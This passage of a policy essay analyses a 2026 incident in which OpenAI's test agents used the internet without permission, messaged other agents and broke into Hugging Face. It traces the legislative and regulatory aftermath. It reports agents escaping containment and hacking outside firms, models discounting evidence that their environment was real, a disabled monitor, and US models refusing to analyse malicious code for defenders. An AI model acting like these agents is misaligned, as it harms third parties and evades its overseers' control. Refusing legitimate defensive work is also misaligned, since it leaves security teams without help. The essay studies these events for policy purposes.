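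OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) shows how much warning the company had. In late May one of its teams saw an AI agent using the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other agents. On 5 July security staff began responding to an outage the agents had caused, but those leading the response did not know what the messages meant, and the tests later resumed. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led its staff to the cause.

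About eight weeks passed between the first sign and the alarm. As in Valencia, the people who had the information did not make the decisions. OpenAI also had not switched on one of its monitoring systems for these tests. OpenAI later found that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Other companies then reported similar cases. Anthropic searched its records and disclosed four between 30 July and 9 September. It wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta disclosed a case on 6 August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken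 into three companies.

OpenAI did more than any government required of it. It paused part of the training of its latest models and was still holding back its largest planned training run in late August. Under a new rule, staff are supposed to stop an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts about it is false. Like automatic famine payments, the rule doesn't require proof that the danger is real before anyone acts. But OpenAI wrote the rule for itself and can drop it if a delay becomes expensive.

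### From letters and bills to laws

Two days later, on 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous AI system. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) lists possible triggers, including ten deaths, $100 million of damage, or an attempt by a system to evade shutdown. Companies that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day.

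By 26 November the bill was still in committee. It might not have applied to the incident that prompted it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began during a test, and OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved. Even if the bill passed, the government would depend on the companies' cooperation, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

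A broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, predated the incident. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had published a 269-page draft on 4 June. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety information and submit to outside review, and would have blocked many state AI laws for three years. A single bill could have gone to as many as eight committees, so they split it up. On 23 July they introduced the main safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if a catastrophe were imminent. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the pieces had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

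The two sponsors have since diverged. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte on a version that would leave stricter state laws in force. Lawmakers also disagree about who should regulate AI, not only how, and future committee chairs have lobbied against a special AI panel that could take over part of their work.

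Officials used the investigative powers they already had. On 3 August, fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident, and the leaders of a House subcommittee called in Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for a briefing. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry that began over the summer. These steps can uncover what went wrong, but they don't by themselves stop a company from running the same test again.

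On 12 September, after the resignation at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Two days later Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

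On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the heads of six companies. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee to receive the reports. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord contains no penalties and does not specify who picks the auditors or what standards they apply. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026), Musk called the arrangement "grading each other's homework" but thought it better than companies assessing only themselves. Self-policing did have some effect, as OpenAI had postponed a new model the day before the signing because it failed the company's own safety tests.

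Trump's tone softened after September, but by 19 November he had not accepted any binding limit on the companies. On the day of the accord he promised that he would "never stifle" AI, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). On 4 October he announced a federal task force, which he called the Super Intelligence Force, under the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters, as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

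Most of what the United States and China have agreed to do about AI is talk. Axios reported that after a September summit the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents. When Trump met President Xi Jinping again in November, he said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The American treasury secretary said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, neither government put that in writing. The incident channel could still help one country learn sooner what has gone wrong in the other.

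The binding rules have come from American states. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day and will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

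The California and New York legislatures passed their laws in 2025, before Anthropic disclosed the hacking campaign, so they were responding mainly to forecasts, like the governments that banned CFCs in spray cans. The table measures every delay from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, although the state laws were not responses to it.

| Step | Kind | Date | Days after 21 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
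| AI Kill Switch Act introduced | Bill | 23 July 2026 | 2 |
| Letters from state attorneys general and a House subcommittee | Demand for information | 3 August 2026 | 13 |
| Amodei's essay | Statement | 12 September 2026 | 53 |
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement | 29 September 2026 | 70 |
| Federal task force | Presidential announcement | 4 October 2026 | 75 |
| Trade commission confirms subpoenas | Investigation | Mid-October 2026 | About 85 |
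| New York and Illinois laws take effect | Law | 1 January 2027 | 164 |
| Illinois audits begin | Law | 2028 | At least 529 |

By 4 December, 136 days after the disclosure, Congress had passed no general law on the safety of advanced AI. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on what such a law should contain. Its prospects have improved, though. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lieu will join his party's leadership in the House. In an exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice.

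### Legislative delay and the pace of AI

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

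The governor of Illinois signed the state's law in July 2026, about 18 months before the audits begin. If the trend holds, time horizons will meanwhile grow by a factor of

2^(18 ÷ 3.6) = 2⁵ = 32

From 27 hours, that would take them to about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Growth from one hour to 27 hours in the 20 months to November 2026 is a doubling every 4.2 months, which would make the factor about 20. METR changed some of its tasks as models improved, so neither figure is exact, and nobody knows whether the growth will continue until 2028. Even so, the first auditors in Illinois will probably examine systems far more capable than any legislators had seen when they wrote the law.

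By waiting until 2028, Illinois loses the protection that audits might have provided in 2026 and 2027. The law won't be obsolete when the audits begin, because auditors will examine the models of 2028. A model that can finish a task 32 times as long is not necessarily 32 times as dangerous, and a time horizon measured on software tasks is weak evidence of whether a model will obey its developers.

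Some of the wait may also be necessary. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think neither the government nor outside evaluators are ready to test models on a large scale before release. If an audit law took effect tomorrow, auditors might produce a lot of paperwork without knowing what to look for. Illinois has already made its decision, and part of the remaining 18 months of its response time is mobilisation.

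Delay weakens fixed technical definitions more than it weakens general duties. The AI Kill Switch Act generally covers systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a ban on AI development, that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 every year. In 18 months, matching a system that costs $100 million today could then cost about $19 million, well below the limit. Congress could avoid this by setting limits that are easy to tighten, like those in the Montreal Protocol.

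Governments have reacted to AI faster than they did to COVID-19, if time is measured in doublings. At a doubling every three days, there were nearly 28 doublings in the 83 days between Wuhan's announcement and Britain's first lockdown, compared with five for AI before the Illinois audits. At METR's pace, the 20 doublings in Shah's comparison would take six years, not the ten years given by the invented figure. This supports Shah's view that institutions have more time with AI. But an epidemic starts from a few cases, whereas nobody knows how many doublings remain before an AI system can do irreversible harm. The Illinois audits will come too late if only three remain, but fifteen would give the state time to find and correct mistakes in them.

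The most capable systems may also be hidden from people outside the companies that build them. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from an American security think tank, says that in early 2026 the models companies used internally were about two months ahead of those they had released. At METR's pace, a two-month lead means a time horizon almost 50% longer. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was one of these internal models, and officials had no established way to find out how capable it was.

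### Why July's incident drew attention

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests two reasons why people noticed this incident after ignoring so many others. An AI escaping from a laboratory makes a good story, and the companies themselves told the public that it mattered, with OpenAI calling it unprecedented. By contrast, little-known security companies supplied the details of the attacks in Mexico.

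Presentation probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic gave the 2025 hacking campaign its own announcement and a full report, and newspapers put it on their front pages, but people still lost interest within weeks. It may matter more that human hackers were behind that campaign, which made it easy to see as another case of Chinese espionage. Nobody had ordered the attack on Hugging Face, so only the models and their developer were left to blame.

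Hugging Face had also reported the attack before anyone knew the cause, which made it much harder for OpenAI to keep quiet. CNAS cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than those they can contain. An OpenAI employee told Time that related incidents had been happening internally for a while. The public may therefore get no warning until an AI system has escaped containment.

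Earlier warnings may also have had more effect than they seemed to at the time. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Kahn and Forlini, doubted that the Hugging Face incident would lead to regulation on its own, but thought that Mythos had already alarmed American policymakers. On 25 June, almost a month before OpenAI's disclosure, Moran had introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents. This fits Grace's account, in which concern builds gradually, better than the idea of a single alarm.

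*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, the source of the conditions for a successful warning shot discussed earlier, helps explain why so much attention led to so little legislation. The incident met several of those conditions: it was real, sudden, and surprising to most people outside the field, and OpenAI itself said its models were responsible. It also seems to have come early, while the damage was small, though we can judge that only in hindsight.

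The incident did much worse on whether people felt its effects. It caused no power cuts or petrol queues, and most people had probably never used Hugging Face. The limited damage was fortunate, but it also made the incident a weak warning.

It is less clear whether the incident turned people against AI development. In a September poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but they had other reasons to think so, including job losses and data centres. Some of those closest to the incident wanted more AI. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to investigate the attack because American models kept refusing to analyse malicious code. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders need open models without such restrictions.

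Finally, having a plan ready helps less when rival plans are ready too, and supporters of the available policies had not agreed on one. Trahan and Obernolte had published a detailed draft seven weeks earlier, and Moran's reporting bill would have addressed an obvious gap. Within two months, lawmakers had added proposals for kill switches, standards for AI agents and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

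These are rough judgments, and someone who thinks the incident should have led to a law could easily grade it more generously. The result so far fits Soares's prediction that a warning shot would not make governments act sensibly. But Congress rarely passes a major law within five months of any event, so it is too early to say the prediction has come true.

### The case for restraint

Perhaps governments were right not to do more. The break-in caused little lasting harm, Hugging Face stopped it, and OpenAI tightened its controls within weeks. Legislators writing a law in late July would have relied on OpenAI's first account, because the company didn't publish its full findings until five weeks later. The AI Kill Switch Act shows the risk of writing a bill too quickly. It was written in two days and might not have covered the incident that prompted it.

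The June controls are an even better example. The government cut off every user of two AI models because of a weakness that other models shared. It gave customers no notice and published no standard that other companies could follow. Five Democratic senators later complained that unpredictable decisions like this would push customers towards Chinese models. Such false alarms may also make people take the next restriction less seriously.

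Hasty rules could also give governments less warning. Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear that a company that finds a dangerous capability in its own model might not tell officials if it expects an arbitrary ban. A government that depends on companies for information has to either require disclosure or make it safe for them.

Others doubt that the danger is as great as the companies say. GZERO Media, a publisher of political analysis, finds the predictions of extinction vague and points out that AI companies had financial reasons to make their products sound powerful before selling shares to the public. The companies might also welcome a slowdown while they struggled to pay for data centres. These motives are a good reason to distrust the companies' forecasts, but not to dismiss the break-in, which Hugging Face itself discovered.

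Trump's main argument is that regulation would let China take the lead. This has some force against a halt that only American companies had to obey, but much less against a duty to report incidents, which takes little time away from building better models and would apply equally to every large developer in the country.

The case for restraint is therefore strong against bans and licensing schemes written in a hurry, but it gives no reason to neglect preparation. GZERO Media itself wants an international body to govern AI. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want a larger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main federal office for testing AI models, which has about $10 million a year. Its British counterpart has about $88 million. Suppose that Congress added $90 million a year, bringing the budget to the top of the range that several think tanks recommend, and that a severe AI-driven attack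 would cost $100 billion. By the cost-loss rule, the money would be well spent if it lowered the yearly chance of such an attack by more than

$90 million ÷ $100,000 million = 0.09%

or about 1 in 1,100.

Preparation also takes longer for some dangers than for others. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think Mythos was comparatively easy to deal with, because a few weeks of early access may have been enough for software companies to find and fix flaws in their own software. If the next model makes it much easier to design a biological weapon, a few weeks will not be enough to develop vaccines, stockpile protective equipment or set up a system for detecting new pathogens.
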